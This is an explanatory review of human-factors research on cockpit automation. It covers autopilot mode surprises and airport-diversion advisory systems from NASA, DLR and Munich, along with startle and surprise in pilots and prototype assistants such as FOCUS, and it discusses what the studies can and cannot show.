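
Pizziol and colleagues do not state the correct response, but the rules imply that the pilot should slow down by a few knots and check that the aircraft is descending again, reselecting the descent if necessary. The pilot can instead disconnect the autopilot and descend by hand. The pilot should also tell the controller, because the aircraft cannot descend at 325 knots with the autopilot engaged.

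A pilot would probably have time to act on such a message. The researchers counted the conflict as unsolved once the aircraft was more than 500 feet from its intended descent path. An aircraft that stays level when it should be descending at 1,000 feet a minute is 500 feet off its path after 30 seconds. The measured times fit this limit. The pilot who solved the conflict made his first relevant move after 25 seconds, while two others moved after 27 and 40 seconds and failed. If a message appeared when the aircraft levelled off and the pilot took the ten seconds assumed for the Asiana and Air France crews, 20 seconds would remain to get the aircraft descending again.

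The pilots in that experiment saw no explanatory messages. Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, tracked pilots' eye movements in a motion simulator and tried out automatically triggered messages about silent mode changes in a small proof-of-concept test. Such a test can show that software detects a conflict and displays the message in time. To show that the explanation speeds recovery, researchers would also need to compare it with no message and with a bare alert, on conflicts the pilots had not rehearsed.

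I found no replication, though one may exist. *Automation Surprises in Safety-critical system* (Dubus, 2024) addresses the same problem in automatic flight systems. *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) focuses on alerting pilots when the automation changes its configuration. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display show the current mode, its goals, how the system works in it and the conditions under which the system will switch to another. Such a display could have shown the pilot in the halted descent the 5-knot rule before it took effect. But even a permanent display helps only if pilots look at it, and most pilots missed the red figure during the climb towards traffic.

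### Estimating what the pilot expects

It would be easy to build a system that explains every automatic mode change, but pilots would find so many messages tiresome. Surprises are uncommon, and harmful ones are rarer. De Boer and Hurts found that fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state. At a rate of three surprises a year, a pilot would encounter less than one such state every three years. To explain only the changes that matter, the software has to estimate what the pilot expects.

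Wen offers a way to express the gap. List the possible interpretations of a situation, and let *p*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *p*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) be the probabilities that the machine and the human assign to interpretation *i*. The distance between them is the cross-entropy,

*d* = −Σ *p*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ln *p*<sub>H</sub>(*i*).

Suppose the autopilot is levelling off and its software assigns that interpretation a probability of 1. If the pilot assigns it 0.9, the distance is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the pilot is nearly sure that the aircraft is still descending and assigns the level-off only 0.1, the distance is about 2.3. The formula is simple to compute, but no instrument can directly measure the pilot's probability, *p*<sub>H</sub>, and Wen acknowledges that differences of interpretation are difficult to measure.

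Pizziol and colleagues propose working backwards from the pilot's actions. After an automatic mode change, their planned model would allow for the pilot having noticed the change, missed it or misunderstood it. If the pilot then did something wrong, the model would search for a missed announcement that would make sense of the action. In the MD-88 climb, for example, turning the vertical speed wheel makes sense if the captain missed the change to the levelling-off mode.

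A weakness of this approach is that the software needs a pilot's action to interpret. The pilots who missed the climb towards traffic did little that it could interpret, because a pilot who has noticed nothing behaves much like one who is content with what the aircraft is doing. An eye tracker could show whether the pilot had looked at the mode display, but not whether the pilot had understood it.

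The software therefore has to act on a guess. Let *p* be the probability that the pilot expects something else, *B* the benefit of a message in that case, and *C* the cost of a message the pilot did not need. A message is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a needed message does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the software should display a message whenever the chance of a mismatch exceeds 10 per cent. But frequent messages would increase *C*, the harm done by each needless one, as they would with HOLD on the 777.

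A system can send a message for every mode change on a list drawn from the autopilot's known logic, without estimating whether the change will surprise the pilot. Engineers can verify such a list on the ground, but pilots will also get messages about changes they already understood. Gervasio and colleagues propose explanations that avert surprise, which requires the system to predict when a pilot's expectations will be violated. This could spare pilots many needless messages, but a wrong prediction can leave a surprised pilot without an explanation.

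For an autopilot with written rules, a designer could combine the two. When the pilot sets 325 knots during the descent, the software can already calculate that the descent will stop. It could display "Descent will stop at 325 knots" at that moment, while the pilot is still handling the speed control and has nothing to recover from. A similar check could have warned of the climb towards traffic, and the one pilot who foresaw that conflict avoided it. The check could not have predicted the disconnection, because a sudden jet stream caused the overspeed.

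### Systems that learn their behaviour

The method cannot be applied directly to systems that learn from data. Rushby's comparison requires both the machine and the pilot's mental model to be described as finite sets of states with rules for moving between them, and a Petri net also needs its places and transitions written out. A neural network that recommends headings has no list of modes to analyse. A small change in the weather data may switch its advice from left to right, with no written condition to include in a message to the pilot.

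Part of the method still works if the learned component operates inside a fixed structure. Suppose a network may only recommend one of four airports, and ordinary software decides when to display a new recommendation. Designers can still model the display rules and find changes that a crew might miss. The software can accurately report that the recommendation has changed and which inputs changed beforehand. But explaining why the network's recommendation changed requires a further method to estimate the reason, and that estimate may be wrong.

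A learned system also makes it harder to predict what the pilot expects. Pizziol and colleagues start from the operating manual and assume that the pilot's mental model matches it. A manual can describe a learned system's purpose and limits, but it cannot list every response in advance. Pilots would form their expectations from experience with the system, and a software update could suddenly make them out of date.

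One untested substitute would be to compare the network's recommendation with that of a simple rule, such as "choose the nearest suitable airport". The software would display an explanation whenever the two differed, on the assumption that the crew would probably be surprised. This would work only to the extent that crews expect what the rule recommends. It would also provide no explanation when the network and the rule made the same mistake.

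## Landing and diversion advice: tests with airline pilots in the United States and Germany

When a flight cannot continue to its destination, the crew must divert to another airport. They compare distance, fuel, weather, runways and facilities, often while still dealing with the problem that forced the diversion. Researchers in the United States and Germany have tested three systems that help crews choose an airport. All three leave the decision to the pilot, so they probably belong to the class that the European regulator calls "assistance to humans". Airport advice is a good test of explanations because it can go wrong in an ordinary way, when the software ranks the options correctly on the data it has but misses a decisive fact.

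### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

NASA built the Emergency Landing Planner to find a route, an approach and a runway for an aircraft in trouble. It estimates the risk of the flight to each airport, the approach and the landing, and ranks the options. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator study in which the planner generally led to quicker and better decisions in very poor weather. But many of the pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind. The displays had not made the risk clear to those who chose a worse option for its long runway, and they tended to crash.

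Ho and colleagues therefore tested three levels of explanation:

- **Control:** weather reports, runway data, airport facilities and a map of the proposed route, with no judgement from the planner.
- **Value:** the same information, plus the estimated chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt, such as 34 per cent.
- **Logic:** all of this, plus separate ratings for the route, the approach and the runway, each with a short reason, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

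Twelve commercial pilots, ten of them captains, worked through six diversions around Denver, two at each level. They used linked PowerPoint slides, with no aircraft to fly and no time limit. For each diversion, they rated the safety of five options and then ranked them from best to worst. The planner's options appeared in random order so that pilots could not copy its ranking, although the percentages at the two higher levels still showed how it ranked them.

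The researchers measured trust with seven statements, which produced a score between 7 and 49. Average trust rose with each level of explanation (*F*(2, 22) = 4.92, *p* < 0.05), but only the difference between control and logic was statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly between the logic level and the value level, where pilots saw the same percentage without the reasons. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pilots trust a list with a percentage and reasons more than a bare list, but it does not show whether the reasons contributed to that trust.

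All twelve pilots preferred the logic display, and one said it had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed. Their safety ratings agreed more closely with the planner's at the logic level than at the control level. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the instructions told pilots which percentages counted as "excellent", "good" and so on, and a pilot could therefore have converted the displayed number into a word. Workload ratings were lowest at the value level, although this difference was not significant either. Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots at that level may have relied on the number and examined less of the other information.

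### Advice that lacked a fact

In three of the six scenarios, the planner gave bad advice because it did not take into account a problem the pilots knew about: a seriously ill passenger, a shattered windshield or a loss of cabin pressure. It still ranked airports by the safety of the flight and the landing, so its top-ranked airport was no longer the best choice. In the medical scenario, for example, the planner's reasons could all be true and still lead to an airport without a suitable hospital. None of the scenarios included a miscalculated risk or a false weather report.

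Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's and with a ranking pooled from all the pilots' answers. In the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Average rank correlation | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, when both had the same facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, when it lacked a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
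| With the pooled pilots, when the planner lacked a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

An ideal explanation would raise agreement in the top row and leave it low in the middle one. The percentage alone came close to this. When the reasons were added, pilots agreed more with the planner in the cases where it lacked a fact, and less with their fellow pilots. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing, but note that the pilots may also have responded differently to the particular scenarios.

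With twelve pilots, this result is only a warning. The differences between levels in the middle row were far from significant (*F*(2, 22) = 0.73), and the pooled ranking is the same pilots' average opinion, not an independent right answer. The other measures don't resolve this. Pilots were as confident in the planner's suggestions when it lacked a fact as when it had them all. They rated their trust only once for every two scenarios, which could include one of each kind, so the trust scores don't show whether trust fell when the planner lacked a fact.

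### What German pilots wanted explained

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been developing its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) since 2021. In an emergency, it rates the surrounding airports and suggests where to divert. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes how the team worked out with pilots what such a system should explain. In early interviews, pilots worried that they might not understand its results, or that interpreting them would take too much effort. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), a master's thesis written within the project, reports that the pilots also wanted to know which criteria the system used and how recent its data were.

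IPAS shows "information chunks", excerpts from its calculation that pilots can interpret with their professional knowledge, because the team concluded that pilots did not need an explanation of the algorithm. Each airport has an overall rating and six coloured symbols for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. If the wind symbol is amber, for example, a pilot can open a page with the actual values.

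This saves reading time but depends on pilots interpreting the symbols correctly. Würfel and Flemisch tested a working version with seven airline pilots in five simulated emergencies. Small green and red arrows showed how much weight the AI gave to each factor, but some pilots took them for forecasts. A pilot could then see an arrow beside the wind and wrongly conclude that the wind was about to change, even if the arrow accurately showed the wind's weight in the calculation. Pilots also interpreted red differently. Some read it as "outside the permitted limits", while others thought it meant a value that the AI considered bad.

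The seven pilots said the system helped them choose an airport and consider more options. But the experiment did not compare their decisions with those of pilots who had no such help, and Würfel and Flemisch name that comparison as a next step.

### Eighteen pilots, with and without explanation pages

Ternus extended IPAS to normal flight, where it displays messages along a timeline of the route. A message might warn of a strong crosswind at the destination and advise the crew to prepare for a diversion. She tested this version with 18 pilots in a flat-panel simulator of an Airbus A320-family cockpit, after excluding a nineteenth because of an interface error. Nine pilots could open pages that gave the reason for each message and its advice, the source of the data, a confidence level and the values used to rate each airport. The other nine received the same messages without these pages. Ternus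 matched the groups by age and attitude to AI, and each pilot experienced two flights to Munich.

Ternus wrote the ten messages by hand, with help from two pilots and an aerospace engineer, rather than generating them with AI. None contained a deliberate error, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanation pages helped pilots reject wrong advice.

The pilots answered four trust questionnaires after each flight. On the first general question about trust, the groups with and without explanation pages gave the same average, 3.67 out of 5 after the first flight and 3.78 after the second. The group without the pages found the system slightly more understandable after the first flight (4.02 against 3.85). The only statistically significant difference came after the second flight, when pilots with the pages agreed more that they had enough information to trust the system adequately (3.78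 against 2.67). With so many questions, this one result could be due to chance, but it is consistent with 14 of the 18 pilots saying they wanted more explanatory detail than they had.

Several pilots with access to the explanation pages forgot they could open them, and some used them only after a reminder. The comparison was therefore between pilots with and without access to explanations, and some of those with access hardly used them. Pilots also overlooked new messages when the pop-ups had disappeared and only a changed number on an icon remained.

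A later poster, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), also compares two versions of IPAS. It concludes that more transparency did not necessarily raise trust but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. If this conclusion rests on ratings like those in the thesis, it would be safer to say that pilots felt better equipped to judge. Another DLR study, *Mayday, Mayday!* (Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi), examined eight pilots' workload ratings and heart rate variability during simulated emergencies, with IPAS as one of several factors. Both measures concern strain, which can fall while decisions get worse.

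IPAS was part of LOKI, a four-year project that studied AI for pilots and air traffic controllers. In 2026 the project reported that accuracy alone would not persuade pilots to rely on a recommendation. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots also wanted to know the system's reasons and limitations so that they could check its advice against their own experience. The project concluded that trust develops gradually, with training and step-by-step introduction. It also reported that a sector could handle up to 25 per cent more traffic than its current maximum, but this figure comes from simulations that paired human controllers with a digital one and doesn't measure whether explanations help pilots.

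### Forward and backward support in Munich

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a study with 32 professional pilots, showed that pilots who asked about a system's limitations had good reason to. It compared two ways of supporting a diversion. A recommendation encourages backward reasoning, where the pilot starts from the suggested airport and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. The alternative supports forward reasoning, where the pilot starts from the situation and works towards a choice. Airlines teach a forward procedure called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for thought before the decision.

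The researchers built four versions of a tablet application around the same table of airports and gave each version to eight pilots.

| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Table only |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights |
| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency |
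| Combined | Table with highlights | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights |

The explanation consisted of highlights, with yellow marking a criterion that an airport barely met and red marking one it did not meet. Continuous support used the same colours to point out possible problems but never recommended an airport.

A hand-tuned formula produced the recommendations. For each airport *a*, it added up scores *s*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) for criteria such as fuel and crosswind, each multiplied by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>:

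*S*(*a*) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub>(*a*).

The highlights showed pilots which criteria an airport did badly on, but not how much each one counted. Because every recommendation came with highlights, the study could not measure the effect of recommendations without an explanation.

Each pilot worked alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator and faced three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the researchers had intended. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this advice, because four pilots in a preparatory discussion had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support, mostly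 because it was about ten minutes closer.

### The airport that was filling up

The third emergency, a sudden closure of Hamburg airport, tested over-reliance. The software recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good ground connections. But it had no traffic data, and other flights bound for Hamburg would also be diverting to Hanover. In the real event behind this scenario, Hanover had filled up. If pilots said they would ask about traffic, the experimenter told them that Hanover was running out of capacity. Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic counted as over-reliant.

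The table combines the pilots' choices with the reasons they gave.

| Pilots, out of eight in each group | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report the large difference between six over-reliant pilots and one as significant (*p* = 0.02, one-sided), but the result is fragile. The estimated risk is six times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 39 times, and a standard correction for the three comparisons with the baseline would require a *p*-value below 0.017.

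The second row is more informative because it counts only the pilots who thought beyond the data on the screen. Five did so in the baseline group and two in the group with recommendations (*p* = 0.16, same one-sided test). Two of the baseline pilots avoided Hanover without mentioning traffic, because they liked Berlin for other reasons, so part of that group's success was luck, as it was for the MD-88 captain.

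Continuous support did not clearly solve the problem. Four of the eight pilots who used it chose Hanover, a worse airport, although the software made no recommendation. One cause was that the software highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. The information was accurate, but the colour gave it too much emphasis and pushed pilots towards Hanover. Many pilots who saw the highlight judged the runway harmless but still found the red hard to ignore. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same runway data without the colour and hardly commented on them.

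Before the experiment, the researchers had told all the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table. NASA's pilots had received a similar warning that the planner lacked information about passengers. A general statement in a briefing was apparently not enough to make most pilots in the recommendation group ask what was missing an hour later. A line beside the advice might work better:

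*Hanover: weather, runway and fuel suitable. Traffic not checked.*

Nobody has tested that line, but the interviews suggest that pilots would want it. Seventeen of the 32 asked exactly what the displayed values covered, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. Much research on explainable AI focuses on how a model reached its output, but these pilots mostly wanted to know what the displayed numbers meant.

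### Decision times and interrupted plans

Continuous support did not slow pilots' decisions, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to do so while reducing over-reliance. In the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided on average 85 seconds sooner than the baseline group, those with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. Only the last two differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another. In the medical emergency, the group with both was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone (*p* = 0.07). In the Hamburg case, which involved no time pressure, the versions made no measurable difference.

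The pilots' remarks suggest that recommendations alone saved less time than one might expect because pilots spent some of the saved time checking the advice. In the medical emergency, many pilots in the combined group had already picked Casablanca as their diversion airport in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight in that group treated the recommendation as confirmation, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations.

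Some of the advantage comes from how the researchers measured time. The clock started when the pilot opened the application or switched it to emergency mode. By then, pilots with continuous support had already been studying the airports, while the others had only the simulator's own displays. The design is meant to let pilots prepare in a quiet phase of flight, but the results cannot separate the benefit of forward reasoning from the benefit of having seen the table earlier.

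The preparation also often went unused when events interrupted it. With continuous support alone, five of the eight pilots used a plan they had prepared when the passenger fell ill, but only two did so after the engine failure and two after the closure of Hamburg. These are minimum counts, since pilots may have used a plan without mentioning it. After the engine failed, pilots spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess the airports. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

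### Miller's case against defending a recommendation

The psychology behind the Munich study draws heavily on *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), a position paper which argues that most explainable AI helps people in the wrong way. A typical system recommends an option and then gives reasons for it. People may ignore the recommendation because they distrust it, or fix on it and stop looking for alternatives. More explanation does not necessarily help, because explaining the recommended option gives people no reason to think another might be good.

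This applies even to contrastive explanations, which Miller had recommended in earlier work. They would have suited the MD-88 captain, whose question had one correct answer, but they are less suited to a pilot choosing between Hanover and Berlin. "Hanover instead of Berlin because Berlin's runway is wet" gives a reason against Berlin but leaves out the reasons for it.

Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, lets the user choose the hypothesis. The system may narrow the field to a few plausible options, but it need not say which is best. When the user picks one, it shows the evidence for and against that option and, on request, compares any two. For a pilot who favours Hanover, the display might read:

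- **For:** close to Hamburg; good ground connections; suitable weather.
- **Against:** other diverted flights likely to arrive; parking space uncertain.

Miller bases this on research into how experts make sense of events, which describes the same use of frames that Rankin and colleagues found in pilots' accounts of surprise. He cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who simply kept an open mind did little better. The best performers committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A pilot's quick first choice is therefore useful, provided something prompts the pilot to test it.

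He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes mental effort. He says the approach suits infrequent, consequential decisions where the user has time to explore. Recommendations, he accepts, may work better for some tasks, such as decisions made in large numbers.

### How far the Munich results support him

None of the four versions implemented the system Miller proposed. Continuous support pointed out possible problems at every airport but did not present a case for or against the one the pilot favoured. The closest feature to his proposal was in the two versions with recommendations, where pilots could edit the criteria and see how the ranking changed. One pilot tried to get the software to recommend his preferred airport, failed, and began to reconsider. Miller wants this kind of challenge, although here a recommendation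 prompted it.

The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves. In the engine failure, all eight pilots in that group started from the software's suggestions. Both findings support Miller's view that recommendations narrow people's thinking. But withholding recommendations is not clearly better than giving them. Six pilots were over-reliant with recommendations and four with continuous support, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.30, one-sided). With the combined version, three were over-reliant, and pilots were quickest on average in the engine failure. If anything, the results favour letting pilots form a view first and then showing them a recommendation to compare it with.

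Several pilots proposed this themselves. One captain compared it to good cockpit practice, since a captain who announces his choice first will probably hear only agreement from the first officer. As for recommendations in general, 17 pilots found them helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

The closure of Hamburg also shows a problem that Miller's framework does not solve. A system can list evidence against Hanover only if it has that evidence, and the Munich software had no traffic data. A display based on Miller's framework would therefore have shown a short list of arguments against Hanover, which a pilot might have taken as a point in Hanover's favour. The NASA planner would have had the same problem with a sick passenger. Pilots have to think of the missing factor themselves, and a list of evidence can encourage that only if it shows what it leaves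 out.

Wrong emphasis is just as hard to avoid. The red highlight on Berlin's runway was evidence against an option, as Miller recommends, but it misled pilots because the software marked a trivial drawback in the same colour as a serious one.

### Choosing an airport and recovering from a surprise

These studies concern decisions that take minutes. In the engine failure, the baseline group must have needed at least two minutes on average, since the combined group was 119 seconds faster. In two minutes, a pilot can read a table, open a page of reasons and ask air traffic control about Hanover. Miller's approach, which lists evidence for and against several hypotheses, needs that time. It would probably come too late to help when an aircraft is losing speed close to the ground, as in the Asiana accident, where the crew had 34 seconds from 500 feet to impact.

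The experiments also did not require pilots to notice a problem or work out what it was. A pop-up message in the Munich study and the slides in the NASA study announced each emergency and named its cause. The Munich pilots stated where they would land but did not have to fly there, and the NASA pilots had only slides. The earlier planner study, in which some pilots crashed in the simulator, came closer to measuring an outcome, but it did not compare levels of explanation.

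Trust ratings are no substitute for measuring over-reliance. Experiments that deliberately make automation fail measure it more directly, but most of them used other tasks.

Continuous support helped most when the emergency matched what the pilot had prepared for. It helped less when pilots had to deal with an engine problem first or when the emergency was of another kind. This may be the finding most relevant to automation surprise, which often both interrupts pilots' plans and presents a problem they had not prepared for.

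## Assistants for the first seconds after a startling event

A pilot choosing between Hanover and Berlin has minutes to read a table, but after a lightning strike or a sudden stall, the pilot has to control the aircraft within seconds and may be thinking less clearly than usual. An assistant for that moment can present only what the pilot can take in, which limits how much it can explain.

### Startle and surprise

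Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang, while surprise is a slower response to events that do not fit expectations. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023), the startle reflex begins about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus. It disrupts basic movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and people process information less well for 30 to 60 seconds.

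A bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, but surprise can occur without any stimulus because an expected event fails to happen, as when the MD-88 did not level off at 5,000 feet. Many automation surprises probably arise this way, and an assistant that waits for signs of startle would miss them. Diarra and colleagues cite a count of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 in which 902 mentioned surprise and 134 mentioned startle.

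Startle and surprise may also affect pilots differently. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a motion simulator, with events such as a lightning strike or a flight display that went black. As they flew, they heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. The more startled they said they were, the more slowly they responded to the numbers, but their ratings of surprise were not significantly associated with speed. Surprise could still be harmful, because the number task measures spare attention, and a pilot can answer promptly while misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing.

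### Twenty pilots and an unexpected stall

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues measured how surprise affects pilots' flying. Twenty airline pilots first practised eight recoveries in a motion simulator, four of them from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half faced the expected stall first. The simulator produced the stall with a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

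In the anticipated version, the researchers told pilots that they would stall when they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, they led pilots to believe that a different experiment, about misleading sensations of motion, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers.

The researchers then checked the recordings for four steps of the recovery procedure that the US aviation regulator recommends. One step involves pitch trim, a setting that holds the nose up or down without pressure on the controls.

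| Pilots, out of 20, who carried out the step | Stall anticipated | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle at least two seconds before using the controls | 11 | 6 |
| Started by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down promptly and long enough to prevent late or repeated stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used pitch trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

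All four differences were statistically significant. Altogether, the pilots passed 46 of 80 checks when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they did not. Yet every pilot recovered both times, and none came close to a critical safety limit.

Surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0 and lost about 185 feet more altitude, but Landman and colleagues warn that the sickness question probably influenced these figures. The question may also have contributed to the largest difference in the table. Because one wing stalled before the other, a pilot who looked up two seconds late may have faced a steeper roll and had more reason to correct it immediately.

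Much of the problem would not have shown up in the pilots' own ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3. But pilots gave similar answers in both conditions when asked whether they had immediately known how to respond (2.8 against 3.5, where higher means more confused), and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

These pilots had just practised the procedure, and the control column shook to warn them of the stall. Telling them about the tailwind would hardly have helped, since the recovery is the same whatever caused the stall. It might have helped more to tell them that the simulator had also moved the pitch trim to nearly half of its nose-up range, which none of them noticed. The message "Trim is nose-up" would convey this in three words and direct pilots to the step they most often left out.

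### A checklist that helped later and hurt at first

Pilots may act before they have read even a short message. If they took as long as was assumed for the Asiana and Air France crews, they would have needed six seconds to notice and read a message shown at the start of this stall. The average surprised pilot had already moved the controls by then.

*Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) reports a controlled test of a four-step checklist for use after a startling event: relax, call out the basic flight parameters, outline the problem and make a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and twelve without it. In four test scenarios, the checklist group's later planning and decisions were significantly better, but their immediate responses were worse. Landman attributes the worse responses to a tendency to start the steps too soon. An assistant that offers a diagnosis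 before the pilot has control of the aircraft could well worsen immediate responses in the same way.

### What FOCUS does

*FOCUS*, by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, describes a prototype assistant for a startled pilot who is flying alone, called the Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations. FOCUS is supposed to detect startle and switch itself on, but the team had not built this part, so a researcher stood in for the detector during the tests.

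When the support starts, an icon of two people helping each other appears on the main displays for half a second. Green light around the screens and in the cockpit then brightens and dims over ten seconds to pace the pilot's breathing. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute, like a calm heartbeat. The team took the idea of calming the pilot first from Landman's checklist and from a technique in *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* by EASA, the European aviation regulator. EASA reports a trial of the technique with 40 KLM pilots. The technique is meant to shorten the effects of startle, since nobody can suppress the reflex.

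FOCUS also directs the pilot's attention, using an eye tracker. It keeps a score for each flight parameter, based on how long ago the pilot looked at it, how important it is and how fast it is changing. When the score falls too low, a coloured box appears around the instrument. If the pilot still does not look, the box changes from a caution to a warning. It should disappear when the pilot glances at the instrument. The box doesn't show whether the value is wrong or why it matters.

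A tablet at the pilot's side displays the explanation. It shows the pilot's heart rate, partly to explain why FOCUS switched itself on, and an overall score for how well the pilot is keeping up with the instruments. The pilot can also use the tablet to turn each function on or off.

### Can software detect a startled pilot?

Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, worked on the missing detector. They used recordings of heart activity, blood flow, skin conductance and breathing from 34 people with no flight experience doing a computer task modelled on a pilot's work. A loud noise startled half of them, and a reversed picture on the screen surprised the other half. Software that analysed the recordings afterwards told startle from surprise with 85.7 per cent accuracy. When it also had to recognise a calm baseline,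 accuracy fell to 74.9 per cent.

Those figures come from only 17 samples of each state. Similar error rates would also produce many false alarms in flight, where startle is rare. The best result for telling startle from baseline was 88.8 per cent, using three-second stretches of data. An hour contains 1,200 such stretches, so software that misjudged 11.2 per cent of the calm ones would raise about 134 false alarms an hour. A working system could react only to stronger evidence, but it would then react later or miss more real cases.

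### Five pilots try FOCUS

Four pilots qualified on the A320 and one on Boeing aircraft tried FOCUS in an A320 simulator, each flying alone. They knew how the assistant worked but not what would happen. In one scenario, lightning struck on the final approach and disconnected the automation. In the other, cargo broke loose after take-off and pitched the nose up. Only three pilots flew the second scenario because time ran out. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lightning scored 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise, while the cargo shift scored 3.7 and 5.0.

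Pilots valued the boxes most. They were much less convinced by the breathing light, and none noticed the wristband. One pilot had missed a change of speed and was glad that FOCUS drew his attention back to it. Another thought he would have checked the right instruments anyway, but that the boxes had saved him time. One began to follow the breathing light only during its last cycle, and some found it hard to think about breathing while dealing with failed automation.

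The boxes also confused pilots who neglected several instruments, because red boxes accumulated until the pilots no longer knew where to look first. Several times, the eye tracker failed to register glances at the heading and at the aircraft's position relative to the runway beam, so those boxes stayed red even while pilots were looking at them.

None of the five pilots found the heart rate display useful. One watched it until the support started, and the other four did not look at the tablet during the exercises, so the explanation went unread when it was meant to help. Duchevet and colleagues suggest that pilots might use training and post-flight debriefings to learn how the assistant reasons, though they consider it dangerous to rely only on trust built on the ground.

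The pilots were unsure whether FOCUS reduced the harmful effects of startle and surprise. The test could not show whether it did, because nobody flew the scenarios without FOCUS.

### An assistant that runs the checklist

In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) at Cranfield University in England simulated a flight in which one pilot had become incapacitated and the oil in the left engine then overheated. Their assistant worked through the engine shutdown checklist by itself, pausing for five to ten seconds before each action with a countdown on the display. The researchers also tried a spoken commentary and throttle levers that moved by themselves.

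Four pilots took part: two military pilots, one commercial and test pilot, and one private pilot. Each flew six or eight versions, and in some of these the pilot returned to the cockpit after the assistant had acted alone. The researchers interviewed the pilots after each version and did not measure recovery.

The pilots wanted to know what the assistant was about to do, whether it had done it, and which steps it had left to them. One watched the countdown run out and only then realised that the next action was his. Another complained of having to take over a half-finished drill. They also wanted to cross-check critical actions, such as shutting off an engine, because they could object only by switching the whole assistant off.

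The pilots mostly disliked the spoken commentary because it could drown out air traffic control. Several preferred a tone, or speech only for important outcomes. One liked the voice but wanted a way to silence it. Yet Saunders and colleagues conclude from the same interviews that speech helped pilots follow what the assistant was doing. One suggestion was for the assistant to announce its own actions instead of reading out the checklist, so that the pilot could compare the two.

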